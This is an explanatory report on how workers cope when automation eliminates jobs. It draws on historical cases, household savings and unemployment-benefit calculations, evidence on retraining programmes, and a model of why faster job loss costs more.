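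The numbers of old and new jobs were almost equal, but the same people could not necessarily fill both. Craft jobs declined in every English county, while the new jobs were mostly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire and required different skills. The favourable findings about incumbents are also incomplete, because these censuses recorded people's occupations but not their earnings. The hand-loom weavers show that someone can keep an occupation for decades while it stops paying a living wage.

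More recent American data do include pay. Economists call jobs "routine" if much of the work follows set procedures that a machine or computer could carry out. Cortes (2012), in *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, put sales, clerical, craft and factory jobs in this group and used a survey that followed the same people from 1976 to 2007. Average pay in an occupation can fall simply because its best-paid people leave, so Cortes tracked how each worker's own wage changed while that worker stayed in the same broad type of job.

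By the mid-2000s, pay for routine jobs had fallen by 17% relative to pay for service jobs such as waiting tables, while professional and managerial pay had risen by 25% on the same measure. The routine decline averaged about 0.6% a year. Because the decline is relative, a clerk's pay could still have been rising, but more slowly than pay for service jobs. The long-serving workers in the Washington State layoff study, in contrast, lost about 12% of their hourly pay almost at once.

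People who left routine work often did better in the end than those who stayed. Those who moved to service jobs fell about 14% behind over the first two years, but over ten years their wages grew by 5–12% more. Those who moved into professional or managerial jobs gained 14–16% over ten years. A displaced clerk might not have done as well, because many of these workers chose when to move and had a job to go to, and the more able routine workers were the most likely to move up.

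As in bootmaking, much of the adjustment came through fewer people entering the work. Christopher Smith, a Federal Reserve economist, traced much of the decline in these jobs to fewer young people taking them, according to Equitable Growth's *A polarized future for our labor market?* (2014). Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) likewise describe the adjustment to computers as slow and driven mainly by new workers. The share of the decline due to machines is less certain. *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2016) used a model of the US labour market and found that automation alone explained only a relatively small part of the fall in routine employment.

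### A negotiated change on the docks

On the Pacific coast of the United States, dockworkers negotiated a share of the savings before most of the machines arrived. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited how much cargo a crane could lift in one load and set how many people had to work in a gang. In October 1960 the union agreed to give up many of these restrictions. *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), published by ILWU Local 19, allowed employers to change working methods and use labour-saving devices. In return, according to the labour history site Labor Arts, the existing workforce received guaranteed employment and large increases in wages and benefits.

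The union could bargain because employers needed its consent. Weavers working alone at home had no comparable leverage, and by the time most cities switched to dial, operators' independent unions had been replaced by company unions. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history of San Francisco, criticizes the agreement as a submission to a speed-up of the work and says it divided dockworkers into new ranks. A guarantee for the current workforce also does not protect people the employers have not yet hired, who bear more of the loss, as they do with attrition.

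### How far the cases compare

| Case | Pace | Incumbents | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, US, 1920–40 | Minutes in each exchange, about 60 years nationally | Older operators more often out of work ten years later | About as likely to have a job, but the youngest in lower-paid work |
| Hand-loom weavers, Britain, 1810s–1850s | Decades | Earnings collapsed | Young men were leaving, according to an official in 1840 |
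| Bootmakers, England, 1851–1911 | Decades | Rarely displaced; pay unknown | Fewer joined; new jobs mostly in two counties |
| Routine workers, US, 1976–2007 | Decades | Pay fell 17% relative to service jobs | Fewer joined |
| Dockworkers, US Pacific coast, from 1960 | Negotiated in advance | Guaranteed employment and higher pay | No guarantee |

These cases don't isolate the effect of speed, because too much else differed between them. The telephone operators faced the most abrupt change, but they were young and office work was growing around them. The weavers had decades to adjust but few good alternatives. The best evidence on the effect of speed would come from comparing similar workers in similar cities who lost the same jobs at different rates, and none of these studies makes that comparison.

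The evidence from telephone operators is also limited in scale, because dial switching affected only one large occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the share of working women exposed to it was similar to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. If a technology reduced demand for operators, typists and waitresses in the same few years, the jobs that absorbed the would-be operators would be shrinking too. The hand spinners, whose case is the most discouraging, were closer to that situation.

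Workers' circumstances have also changed. Telephone companies preferred to hire young women who lived with their parents or close relatives, and many of these women expected to stop working when they married. Losing such a job would usually hurt a household less than losing its main income does today. But the United States had no national unemployment insurance until 1935, and a destitute weaver could turn only to charity or poor relief.

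Feigenbaum and Gross thought most modern automation would be slower than a city's cutover to dial telephones, giving young people more time to choose another career. AI makes this less certain. Companies may still need years to reorganise around it, as AT&T did around dial service, but they do not have to install new equipment city by city. A national employer could introduce the same software in all its offices at once, so displaced staff could not move to a city where it still used the old system.

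## How long do savings last after a job loss?

Displaced workers lose income over many years, but they have to pay rent within weeks. Until they find another job, their households have to live on savings, unemployment benefit, a partner's pay or borrowed money. Many American households run out of this money within a few months, and the worker may then have to take whatever job is available.

### The savings runway

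A savings runway is the number of months a household can keep up its spending after pay stops:

runway = liquid savings ÷ (monthly spending − benefits and other income)

Liquid savings are money the household can spend right away, such as bank balances. Home equity and pensions don't count, because turning them into cash can be slow or expensive.

Take two invented workers who live alone in a state that pays half of a worker's earlier wage, up to $450 a week, for 26 weeks. California's rules are roughly these. Ignoring tax on the benefits, their runways look like this:

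| | Clerical worker | Professional with a large mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay before the layoff | $42,000 | $220,000 |
| Monthly spending | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| Liquid savings | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Monthly benefit | $1,750 | $1,950 |
| Monthly shortfall | $1,250 | $9,050 |
| Runway with benefits | 4.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Runway without benefits | 1.7 months | 3.6 months |

The professional has eight times the clerical worker's savings, but they last less than two weeks longer. Unemployment benefits replace only 11% of her earlier pay, compared with 50% for the clerical worker. If $6,000 of her monthly spending goes on the mortgage, she can't cut that part quickly. If her state capped benefits at $1,000 a week, her savings would last six months.

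Other income matters most when the shortfall is small. A partner who brought home $1,250 a month would cover the clerical worker's shortfall for as long as the worker received benefits. The same pay would make the professional's savings last only about three weeks longer. Spending can also rise after a layoff, because many Americans get health insurance through their employer. If replacing it added $1,700 a month to the professional's costs, her savings would last only 3.7 months.

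The formula needs a second step when savings outlast benefits. Financial advisers often recommend saving three months' expenses, which is $9,000 for the clerical worker. At $1,250 a month, that would last more than seven months, but benefits stop after six. She would then have $1,500 left and spend $3,000 a month, so her savings would last six and a half months in total. For the professional, three months' expenses would last about 3.6 months.

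### How much households have saved

In October 2025, 55% of American adults said they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021. Another 15% could have managed by borrowing, selling assets or using other savings, and 30% could not have covered three months by any of these means. These figures come from *Savings and Investments*, a chapter of *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), which reports the results of the Federal Reserve's annual survey of household finances.

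Savings rise steeply with income. Among adults with family incomes below $25,000, 21% had three months' expenses saved, compared with 75% of those with $100,000 or more. Savings also rise with age, and the share was 37% among people under 30 and 71% among those aged 60 and over. Older workers tend to have more savings to use after a job loss, but they take longer to find work. Many younger adults have family to help instead. Nearly half of those under 30 lived with a parent, and 47% had received help with an expense from someone outside their household in the previous year.

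People may overstate how well prepared they are. Only half of adults told the Federal Reserve that they could pay an emergency expense of $2,000 or more from savings right now, and $2,000 is less than three months' expenses for most families. According to the survey, this mismatch exists because some people are willing to use retirement money after three months without a job but not for an immediate bill. Only 38% said they could pay $5,000 or more, so the clerical worker in the example is better prepared than most.

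IBTimes UK's *Americans Have $62,900 in Cash on Average* (2026) reports the latest figures from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve carries out every three years. In 2025 the average family held $62,900 in transaction accounts, which include current and savings accounts, but the median was only $8,200. A small number of rich families account for most of the difference. Even the median overstates what is available for an emergency, because families need part of the balance for upcoming expenses such as rent.

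Real median family income rose 7% between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), but a growing minority of families showed signs of financial stress.

### What unemployment benefits cover

American states set their own unemployment benefits within federal rules. Most pay for up to 26 weeks, though Florida and North Carolina can stop after 12. Benefits typically replace about half of earlier pay, up to a weekly cap that ranges from about $235 in Mississippi to more than $1,000 in Massachusetts.

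Fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received unemployment benefits at any one time in recent years. Some have used up their entitlement, others never apply, and people who quit or are looking for their first job usually don't qualify. Established workers who are laid off are much more likely to qualify, so this figure understates the share of displaced workers who get help. But self-employed contractors generally get nothing, even if they have lost all their work to automation.

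Severance, a payment from the employer on dismissal, works like extra savings. If the professional receives $25,000 after tax, her runway grows from 4.4 months to more than seven under the first formula, or slightly less after accounting for benefits running out. Federal law does not require private employers to pay severance, so whether a worker gets any depends mostly on her contract, her union or the employer's policy.

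### What households do when pay stops

Households cut their spending before their savings run out. In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used anonymised bank records to follow people month by month. Earlier research relied on small household surveys that usually recorded spending only once while a person was out of work.

In a 2017 draft based on nearly 200,000 accounts, Ganong and Noel found that spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6% when people lost their jobs. It stayed fairly steady while they received unemployment benefits, then fell by another 13% when the benefits ran out.

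The drop in spending when benefits end is harder to explain than the drop after the layoff. A layoff can come as a surprise, but people can find out when their benefits will end. A household that planned ahead would save a little each month so that its spending did not fall sharply when the payments stopped. Ganong and Noel concluded that many households put too much weight on the present. Some may also have expected to find work before the last payment arrived.

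Cutting spending by 6% would save the clerical worker $180 a month and make her savings last 4.7 months instead of 4.0. She would still run out of savings before her benefits ended, and would then have to live on $1,750 a month, 42% less than she used to spend. Most people in the bank data must have had other sources of money, since their average spending fell much less than that. The data leave out people who received no benefits, who probably had to cut back sooner.

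Ganong and Noel estimate that extending unemployment benefits does four times as much good through steadier spending as raising them, because an extension provides money when households have already cut back. The estimate leaves out the possibility that longer benefits keep some people out of work longer, which a full assessment would have to include.

*How Do Households Respond to Job Loss?* (Andersen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) combines data from a large bank with government registers to follow Danish households for two years. Households cut their spending by 30% of the income they lost. A family that lost $20,000 over the two years would therefore spend $6,000 less than it otherwise would have.

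Liquid balances covered 50% of the loss, or $10,000 in this example. Everything else, including a partner working more, money from relatives, consumer credit and borrowing against the home, accounts for the remaining 20% or so. Few households in other countries could draw on their bank accounts as heavily without more savings, and unemployment benefits also last much longer in Denmark than in the United States.

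In a Federal Reserve survey of Americans who had struggled with bills in the previous month, about 48% had cut other spending, 42% had paid a bill late, and 12% had sold or pawned something. Among those who could not have covered a $500 emergency from savings, 27% had borrowed or received money from friends or family, compared with 11% of those who could. Many of these people had not lost a job, so their answers are only a guide to what displaced workers do. A long period of unemployment can also lead to missed mortgage payments.

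Among Americans who had not retired, 9% of those laid off in the previous year had cashed out retirement savings, compared with 4% of the rest. The laid-off group was also twice as likely to have reduced its contributions. Withdrawals before the age of 59½ usually incur a 10% penalty as well as income tax. Someone who takes out $10,000 at 45 will also have about $26,500 less at 65, assuming 5% growth a year, and a study of wages would not count these losses.

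### Does a cushion buy a better job or only time?

Manning and Aguirre include liquid savings in their index of workers' ability to cope with job loss. In the evidence they review, savings and benefits let people search longer for a new job, but have only a small effect on their next wage and can raise or lower it.

Chetty (2008) gave two reasons why people who receive unemployment benefits take longer to find work. First, taking a job ends the benefit, which gives people a reason to delay. Economists call this moral hazard. Second, benefits provide cash to people who might otherwise have to accept the first job offered. Chetty called this the liquidity effect and attributed about 60% of the longer search to it.

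Severance helps to separate the two effects because a worker keeps the money even if she finds a job the next day. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007) studied Austria, where employers had to pay two months' earnings to workers they dismissed after at least three years' service. A worker dismissed after 37 months received the payment, while an otherwise similar worker dismissed after 35 months did not. Those who received severance searched longer for a new job but did not earn noticeably more in it.

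Longer unemployment benefits have had mixed effects on wages. In Austria, Nekoei and Weber (2017) found that nine extra weeks of entitlement raised wages in the next job by 0.5%. In Germany, Schmieder and co-authors (2016) found that extensions lowered wages in the next job. Both results make sense if longer benefits have two opposing effects and the net effect depends on which is larger. Longer benefits let people turn down poor offers, but a longer gap in employment can make employers less interested or allow skills to fade.

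Even the Austrian wage gain would not by itself cover the cost of longer benefits. For someone earning $42,000, a 0.5% raise is worth $210 a year. Nine more weeks of the clerical worker's benefit could cost about $3,600, although many people would find work before using all nine.

Longer search can still be worthwhile. The household can keep buying food and paying rent, which is the main purpose of insurance. A worker may also choose a job with a shorter commute, safer conditions or hours that fit around her children, none of which raises her wage. If she had been able to borrow against her future pay, she might have searched just as long without any benefit payments. Banks rarely lend to unemployed people on those terms, so the liquidity effect partly corrects a gap in the credit market, which some economists also treat as a reason to slow automation. But the Austrian severance study can't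 show how much of the extra time people spent searching rather than resting.

A financial cushion may do more for job security than for pay. Manning and Aguirre cite Figueiredo and co-authors (2024), who found that displacement reduced workers' chances of having a permanent job by 19% within a year and by 12% after five years. The loss was significantly smaller among workers who received a lump sum, and the benefit was twice as large for those short of cash. Even at the same wage, a more secure job can matter a lot to someone who has just lost one.

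These studies mostly concern workers whose occupations survived. Extra time helps less when someone is waiting for a kind of job that is disappearing, and she may use up her savings before looking elsewhere. In the German plant closures, the workers who did best usually moved quickly, and many changed industry or occupation. Extra time is more useful if people know early that their old work is unlikely to return.

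### When a whole occupation is searching

People who save for an ordinary job search usually assume that other employers will still be hiring. Suppose local employers hire 25 clerical workers a month, and each displaced worker's savings last four months, as in the example. If 100 lose their jobs at once, the last of them find work just as their savings run out. If 300 lose their jobs and hiring stays the same, 200 are still out of work after four months, and 150 after six months, when benefits stop.

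In practice, some workers would change occupation, move away or retire instead of waiting their turn for a job. But the example shows why savings that are enough when one person loses a job can be too little when many lose theirs at once. Even the extra month of searching that Goldman Sachs found among workers displaced by technology would cost the clerical worker $1,250 while she receives benefits and $3,000 after they end.

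A laid-off worker's other sources of help may fail at the same time. A husband in the same occupation could also lose his job, and former colleagues or relatives in the trade would have less to lend. These sources covered only a small part of lost income in Denmark, but a household with little savings may depend on them.

People who lose their jobs to automation might not get extra weeks of unemployment benefit, because the permanent federal programme that extends benefits in hard times depends on a state's overall unemployment, not on conditions in one occupation. If all 339,200 American bank tellers lost their jobs at once, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. That would be unlikely to trigger an extension in most states, even though the tellers would have little chance of finding similar work.

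Fear of losing a job to AI has not yet led to an obvious rise in savings. One in five American workers told the Federal Reserve in 2025 that they worried AI would replace their job, but the share of adults with three months' expenses saved was the same as in 2024. Some of those who worry may have no money to spare. Among adults who never had anything left at the end of the month, only 13% had saved three months' expenses.

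## How long does retraining take, and does it work?

Retraining can take from two weeks to several years, and its effect on earnings ranges from none to a gain of more than a third. Programmes that pick applicants carefully and train them for jobs employers want to fill have the best record, while ordinary publicly funded courses have a weaker one. Few studies have followed people whose old occupation was disappearing.

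### The main routes

In the United States, most public help comes from job centres funded under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, which replaced the similar Workforce Investment Act. Anyone can use the centres' job listings. Some people also get one-to-one help from staff, and fewer get a voucher for a vocational course. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 200,000 people a year receive vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each.

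Community colleges offer longer courses leading to certificates and two-year degrees. Apprentices learn on the job and earn a wage from the first day. Sector programmes, usually run by local charities, train people for particular jobs in one industry, such as computer support or nursing, and keep in close touch with employers who are hiring. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed the best-studied of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*

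| Route | Usual length | Cost of the teaching | Pay forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search help | A few hours of staff time | Free to the worker | Little or none |
| Short vocational course | About five months | About $2,500, which a voucher may cover | Up to five months' pay |
| Community college | One to two years | Roughly $4,000 a year before grants | Up to a year's pay for each full-time year |
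| Registered apprenticeship | One to six years | The employer usually pays | None, but apprentices earn less than qualified workers |
| Sector programme | Two weeks to a year | About $4,500 to $23,000, mostly from public or charitable funds | Pay for the weeks in class |

The five-month figure comes from a large federal experiment described in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018). The typical trainee started a course about three months after joining the study, and so finished after about eight. The clerical worker in the savings example would use up her savings in four months, so without other income she could not afford to finish a typical course, even a free one.

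### How long it takes to recover the cost

The time a worker needs to recover the cost of training is:

years = (fees + pay forgone) ÷ yearly gain in pay

Suppose a displaced worker could immediately find a job paying $36,000 a year. A course would raise her pay by 10%, or $3,600 a year, until she retires at 65, but she would have to pay the fees herself.

| | Five-month course | One year of college |
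|---|---|---|
| Pay forgone | $15,000 | $36,000 |
| Fees | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Years of work to recover the cost | 4.9 | 11.1 |
| Age at recovery if she starts at 30 | 35 | 42 |
| Age at recovery if she starts at 55 | 60 | 67 |

The 30-year-old comes out ahead either way. The 55-year-old would still be about $7,600 behind at retirement if she chose the year of college, and would need a raise of more than 12% to break even. If later earnings are counted for less, using the 5% discount rate common in layoff studies, recovering the cost of college takes longer, nearly 17 years of work. The 30-year-old still has time for that, but the long wait helps to explain why many older workers are reluctant to retrain.

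Most of the cost is lost pay, which depends on how soon she would otherwise have found a job. If finding one would have taken six months, the year of college costs her $22,000 instead of $40,000, and even the 55-year-old recovers it by age 62. Training is therefore cheapest when jobs are scarce, although a graduate still has to find a job.

### What the experiments found

The strongest evidence comes from studies that used a lottery to decide who could get help, because the people selected should otherwise be like those who weren't. Mathematica, a research firm, ran the largest such study with several partners between 2011 and 2013. It covered more than 34,000 people at job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas. One group could get every service, including money for training. A second could get one-to-one help from staff but no training money for 15 months, and a third could use only the basic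 services.

The offer of training money did not noticeably raise earnings over the next 30 months. People offered the money earned slightly less at first, when more of them were in class, and later only caught up with the others. Mathematica concluded that the training probably had not paid for itself within three years, for either workers or taxpayers.

But the experiment was a weak test of training itself. Half of the first group enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of the second group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If training raised a trainee's pay by $5,000 a year, the nine-point gap in enrolment would make the first group's average pay only $450 higher than the second's, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

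Staff help did better, raising earnings by 7% over three years according to government records and by 20% over 30 months according to a survey. Both gains are surprisingly large, given that the second group received on average only 27 minutes more one-to-one help than the third. Counsellors may have steered people towards more useful courses, since members of the second group were also more likely to earn a qualification. The 7% figure is more reliable, because the government records covered everyone and did not rely on people's memories.

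Sector programmes have produced much larger gains. Katz and colleagues reviewed four evaluations, all using lotteries, which covered eight programmes and 6,465 people.

| Evaluation | Length of training | Earnings gain in second year | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% in year 6 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Up to about 20 weeks | 29% | – |
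| Year Up | One year, half of it an internship | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest | One to three years | Slightly negative | 15% in year 11 |

WorkAdvance raised earnings by 13% over the second and third years. Most of the gain came from better-paid work, as the number of quarters in which people worked rose by only 5%. The program also raised the share of people working in the industry they had trained for, from 21% to 45%.

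The choice of industry mattered a lot. Per Scholas, a WorkAdvance provider in New York that trained people for computer jobs, raised their earnings by 31% over those two years. St. Nick's Alliance, in the same city, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. It got more people into that work, but those jobs paid about the same as the ones they would have had otherwise, so their earnings barely changed.

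These programmes screened out many applicants before the lottery, usually with reading and maths tests and interviews, and in some cases with a drug test. The comparison is still fair because the lottery's losers had passed the same screening, but the results apply only to people who would pass it. Most participants also had low incomes, so they had more room for a raise than a clerical worker who had earned $42,000.

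### Evidence from accidents of policy

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, paid for up to three years of training and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained. An investigator decided whether each layoff qualified, and some approved more cases than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used this variation in place of a lottery, comparing similar workers whose cases happened to go to a lenient or a strict investigator.

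Workers with approved cases earned about $50,000 more in total over the following ten years. This is the most encouraging result for people who lose established jobs, although longer benefits may account for part of it. But the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the ten years. If the 10% raise in the worked example shrank evenly to nothing over ten years, it would add up to $18,000, barely enough to cover the cost of the five-month course and less than half the cost of the year of college.

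*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) linked the college transcripts and earnings of people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s. A year's worth of classes raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. The gain from technical, maths and science classes was 14% for men and 29% for women, while other classes raised earnings little or not at all.

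The 9% gain for men is close to the gain in the worked example, so a year of college would be a doubtful investment for many men in their mid-fifties. This evidence is weaker than Hyman's, because people chose whether to enrol and what to study. The researchers allowed for each person's earlier earnings, but those who chose engineering may have been more able or determined in ways that earnings records do not show.

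### Why the results differ

Comparing people's pay before and after training can make a useless course look effective, because people often enter training just after their pay has collapsed, and some of it would have recovered anyway. For example, a woman who normally earns $40,000 a year might earn at a rate of only $20,000 in the months before a course, then take a job at $36,000 afterwards. The comparison would show an 80% gain, but she would still earn $4,000 less than normal, and she might have found the same job without the course. Economists call the fall in pay before training the Ashenfelter dip.

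Involving employers in retraining seems to help, because it makes a job at the end more likely. In the job-centre experiment, only 41% of people who had access to training money and trained for a specific occupation found work in that occupation, and about one in five trainees dropped out. They were choosing from a large and confusing market. Jacobs and Canedy cite research that counted more than 75,000 eligible courses, with no comparable data on their results.

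Katz and colleagues suggest that firms provide too little training of this kind because a rival can hire the worker away once she has the skills. A programme that serves a whole industry does not have that problem. It also vouches for people whom employers might otherwise overlook. The evidence cannot fully separate the effect of the training from that of the introductions to employers. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed many people in jobs before training them, then switched to training almost everyone first. Earnings gains were larger after the switch, but the difference could be due to chance.

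Results also depend on how long researchers follow participants. Project Quest would have looked like a failure after two years, when most participants were still studying, and its gains became clear only in the fourth year. Longer follow-up would probably improve the job-centre experiment's results less, since its typical trainee had been out of class for almost two years when the survey ended.

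The state of the labour market may also matter. The job-centre experiment took place when unemployment was around 8%. In weak labour markets, some of a programme's benefit can come at other people's expense. Crépon and co-authors (2013), whose French experiment Katz and colleagues discuss, found that job-search help for young people kept other job seekers out of work where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sudden displacement, which can leave hundreds of people competing for the same courses and vacancies, is closer to the high-unemployment case.

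### Does retraining move people into safer work?

Higher pay helps little if the new job is soon lost too. Jacobs and Canedy studied this risk using about 23 million records of people who had left the federal programmes, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% of these records involved formal training. The rest involved lighter help, such as job matching and careers advice, so the study is mainly about what happens to people who do not retrain.

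Their Retrainability Index combines the change in a person's pay with two changes in the kind of work she does:

index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

Each change runs from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counts as success. Someone whose pay component rises by 0.2 while both routine components rise by 0.1 scores 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. She counts as a success even though her new job is easier to automate than her old one.

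Among people who had formal training, 76% earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work. On average, trainees' new jobs were slightly more routine. Jacobs and Canedy describe the average change as a slight improvement, but their formula subtracts the routine-work components, and the averages for those components are above zero.

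Of all participants, with or without training, 45% returned to their old industry and 27% to their old occupation, so almost three-quarters changed occupation. These shares are uncertain because only about 1.2% of the records give an occupation both before and after the programme.

The index has other biases. It leaves out people who never found another job, which makes the programmes look better than they were. Many participants had unusually low pay just before they enrolled, so some of their gains would have come anyway. The records cover only the first year after the programme, which may be too short for the benefits of training to appear. The ranking of trained and untrained people also depends on the choice of weights. In the version of the index that uses occupations, it usually reversed when Jacobs and Canedy tried 500 random sets.

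Apprenticeships did better than most other kinds of training. 71% of apprentices scored above zero, compared with 58% of people who had no training. When Jacobs and Canedy matched participants with similar people, apprenticeship still raised the index by 0.038, while training in general made almost no difference. But apprentices were 28 years old on average, compared with 37 for all participants, and more of them already had jobs when they joined. Matching could not fully remove these differences. Only about 13,000 of the 23 million records were for apprenticeships.

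### Workers whose jobs AI could do

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same federal records. They matched 108,215 people who had trained with similar people who had received only job-search help, and classified jobs by AI exposure scores rather than by how routine the work was. The trainees' old jobs with high scores included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), while movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers had some of the lowest scores.

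After training, people from the more exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more a quarter than the workers they were matched with. People from less exposed occupations gained even more. In a later version of the paper, with data up to 2024, the gain for exposed workers grew from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations.

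These figures may overstate the benefit of retraining. Caseworkers helped decide who could train, and may have chosen people with better prospects. The main sample includes only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before and after the programme, though including the others made little difference. Most importantly, the gains leave out pay lost during the course. A worker who had earned $44,000 a year and gave up five months' pay would need about three years to recover it at a gain of $1,470 a quarter.

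The strongest gains also came when employers were struggling to hire. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. If so, the same courses would help less after a wave of layoffs.

The two papers disagree partly because they count different things as success. Suppose a customer service representative retrains as a truck driver, the most common job after training in the federal programmes, at 16%. Her new job pays more and is less exposed to AI, so she has done well by the measures that Hyman and colleagues use. But if it involves more routine manual work, it lowers her score on the Retrainability Index. Moving from data entry to paralegal work could have the opposite result, because paralegal work is less routine but AI can do much of it.

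Different definitions do not fully explain why the findings differ. Jacobs and Canedy adapted Hyman and colleagues' matching method and still found almost no benefit from training in general, even though pay makes up half of their index. Since similar methods produced such different results for the same programmes, it would be unwise to expect a gain of $3,000 a quarter.

### What to train for when the next job may go too

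The risk that a new occupation will disappear makes long courses harder to justify. In the worked example, if automation had a 10% chance each year of eliminating the 30-year-old's new occupation, and her raise with it, her expected gain over her career would fall to about $35,000. That no longer covers the $40,000 cost of a year in college, but it is still twice the cost of the five-month course.

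Little evidence exists on which occupations to retrain for. In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues found that people who trained for jobs highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees who came from exposed jobs. This gives some support to choosing less exposed jobs, but the two groups overlapped and had different backgrounds, and trainees were not randomly assigned to courses.

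The same paper estimates that 25–40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them tend to move into better-paid work that is *more* exposed to AI. Legal occupations, mostly paralegals in these data, rank highest. Exposure scores cannot show whether AI will make such workers more valuable or replace them, and the pay data cover less than a year after each course.

Jobs with low exposure to AI may be poorly paid or vulnerable to other kinds of automation. Warehouse robots could replace packagers, and self-driving vehicles could replace truck drivers. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of people in the federal programmes go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant, which are in demand but offer little chance of promotion.

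Training for better-paid health care jobs looks more promising. Project Quest trained people for nursing and other health care work, and they were still earning 15% more after 11 years. But the training took one to three years, which few displaced workers could afford without support.

Training providers can also reduce the risk by changing what they teach. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s and a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and its students' earnings rose by a quarter or more both times. But its WorkAdvance students enrolled in 2011–2013, long before AI could write much software, so their success is weak evidence that an IT course would raise earnings now.

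Apprenticeships limit how much a worker can lose because she earns a wage while she learns. An employer who agrees to pay her for several years also has a reason to consider whether the job will last. But she may learn skills that only that employer can use, so Katz and colleagues favour qualifications that a whole industry recognises.

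## Why does the same job loss cost more when it comes faster?

Only a limited number of displaced workers can return to work each year through training, job search and hiring. Economists call this limit adjustment capacity. Most people who lose a job can find another after an ordinary search as long as jobs disappear more slowly than this. When jobs disappear faster, the number of people waiting for work grows and they wait longer, even though the total number of lost jobs is the same.

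### The same 5,000 jobs at different speeds

Suppose a region can place 1,000 displaced workers a year in new jobs, and automation eliminates 5,000 jobs there. If the losses are spread over ten years, 500 people lose their jobs each year, and the region can place them all. If the losses happen over two years, 2,500 people lose their jobs each year but only 1,000 find new ones. At the end of the second year, 3,000 people are still out of work, and placing them all takes another three years.

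| Time over which the 5,000 jobs disappear | Longest queue | Average wait | Total working time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | None | None | None |
| Five years | None | None | None |
| Two years | 3,000 people | 1.5 years | 7,500 years |
| One year | 4,000 people | 2 years | 10,000 years |
| All at once | 5,000 people | 2.5 years | 12,500 years |

If *J* jobs disappear over *T* years and the region can place *C* people a year in new ones, the average wait for a new job is ½(*J*/*C* − *T*) years when jobs disappear faster than the region can place people. In this example, shortening the period of job losses from ten years to five adds no waiting. Shortening it from five years to two means 7,500 more years of lost work in total, or $300 million in lost wages if the new jobs pay $40,000 a year.

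Displaced workers suffer larger losses in recessions, which is consistent with job loss costing more when it comes faster. But employers also hire less in recessions, so those losses reflect both more people looking for work and fewer openings.

### A model of the whole economy

Some people give up before they reach the front of the queue. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) includes this in a model comparing slow and fast transitions with the same amount of automation.

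New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few potential users remain. In the model, *a* is the share of eventual adoption already reached. It grows at a rate of *κa*(1 − *a*) a year, where *κ* sets the adoption speed. Going from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption takes 4.39/*κ* years, which is 14.6 years on the slow path (*κ* = 0.3) and 4.4 years on the fast path (*κ* = 1).

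On both paths, automation eventually does 35% of all work, and a tenth of that share is already automated at the start. In a workforce of one million, another 315,000 people will lose their jobs. At the peak, 26,250 people a year lose their jobs on the slow path and 87,500 on the fast path. In the US labour force of about 170 million, those peaks would be roughly 4.5 million and 15 million people a year. About 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced in 2023–25, so even the slow path is severe by recent standards.

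The number of people who return to work each year is

*Z*(1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)),

where *U* is the number in the queue and *Z* is capacity. When the queue is short, people take about nine and a half months on average, a figure based on records of some 90,000 displaced workers in federally funded training. When the queue equals one year's capacity, the average rises to about 17 months. When it equals three years' capacity, the average is about three years, because the total number returning to work has almost reached its limit. Levy Yeyati's main scenario sets that limit at 26,250 a year per million workers, the same as the slow path's peak.

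While they wait for a new job, workers sometimes get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. They take it if it is worth more to them than waiting. Faster adoption makes waiting less attractive because a new job is further off and may pay less, as many other displaced workers are moving into the same kinds of work.

### How many people leave for good

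On the slow path, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26.0% on the fast path. In the workforce of one million, that is an increase from about 25,000 people to 82,000.

Only the second percentage is a result of the model, because Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings so that the slow path would match a 2024 US survey. In that survey, about 8% of displaced workers had left the labour force after drawing benefits or working again. The share rose from 4% among people under 35 to 18% among those aged 55 to 67. The survey recorded each person's status only once, so it cannot show how many left permanently.

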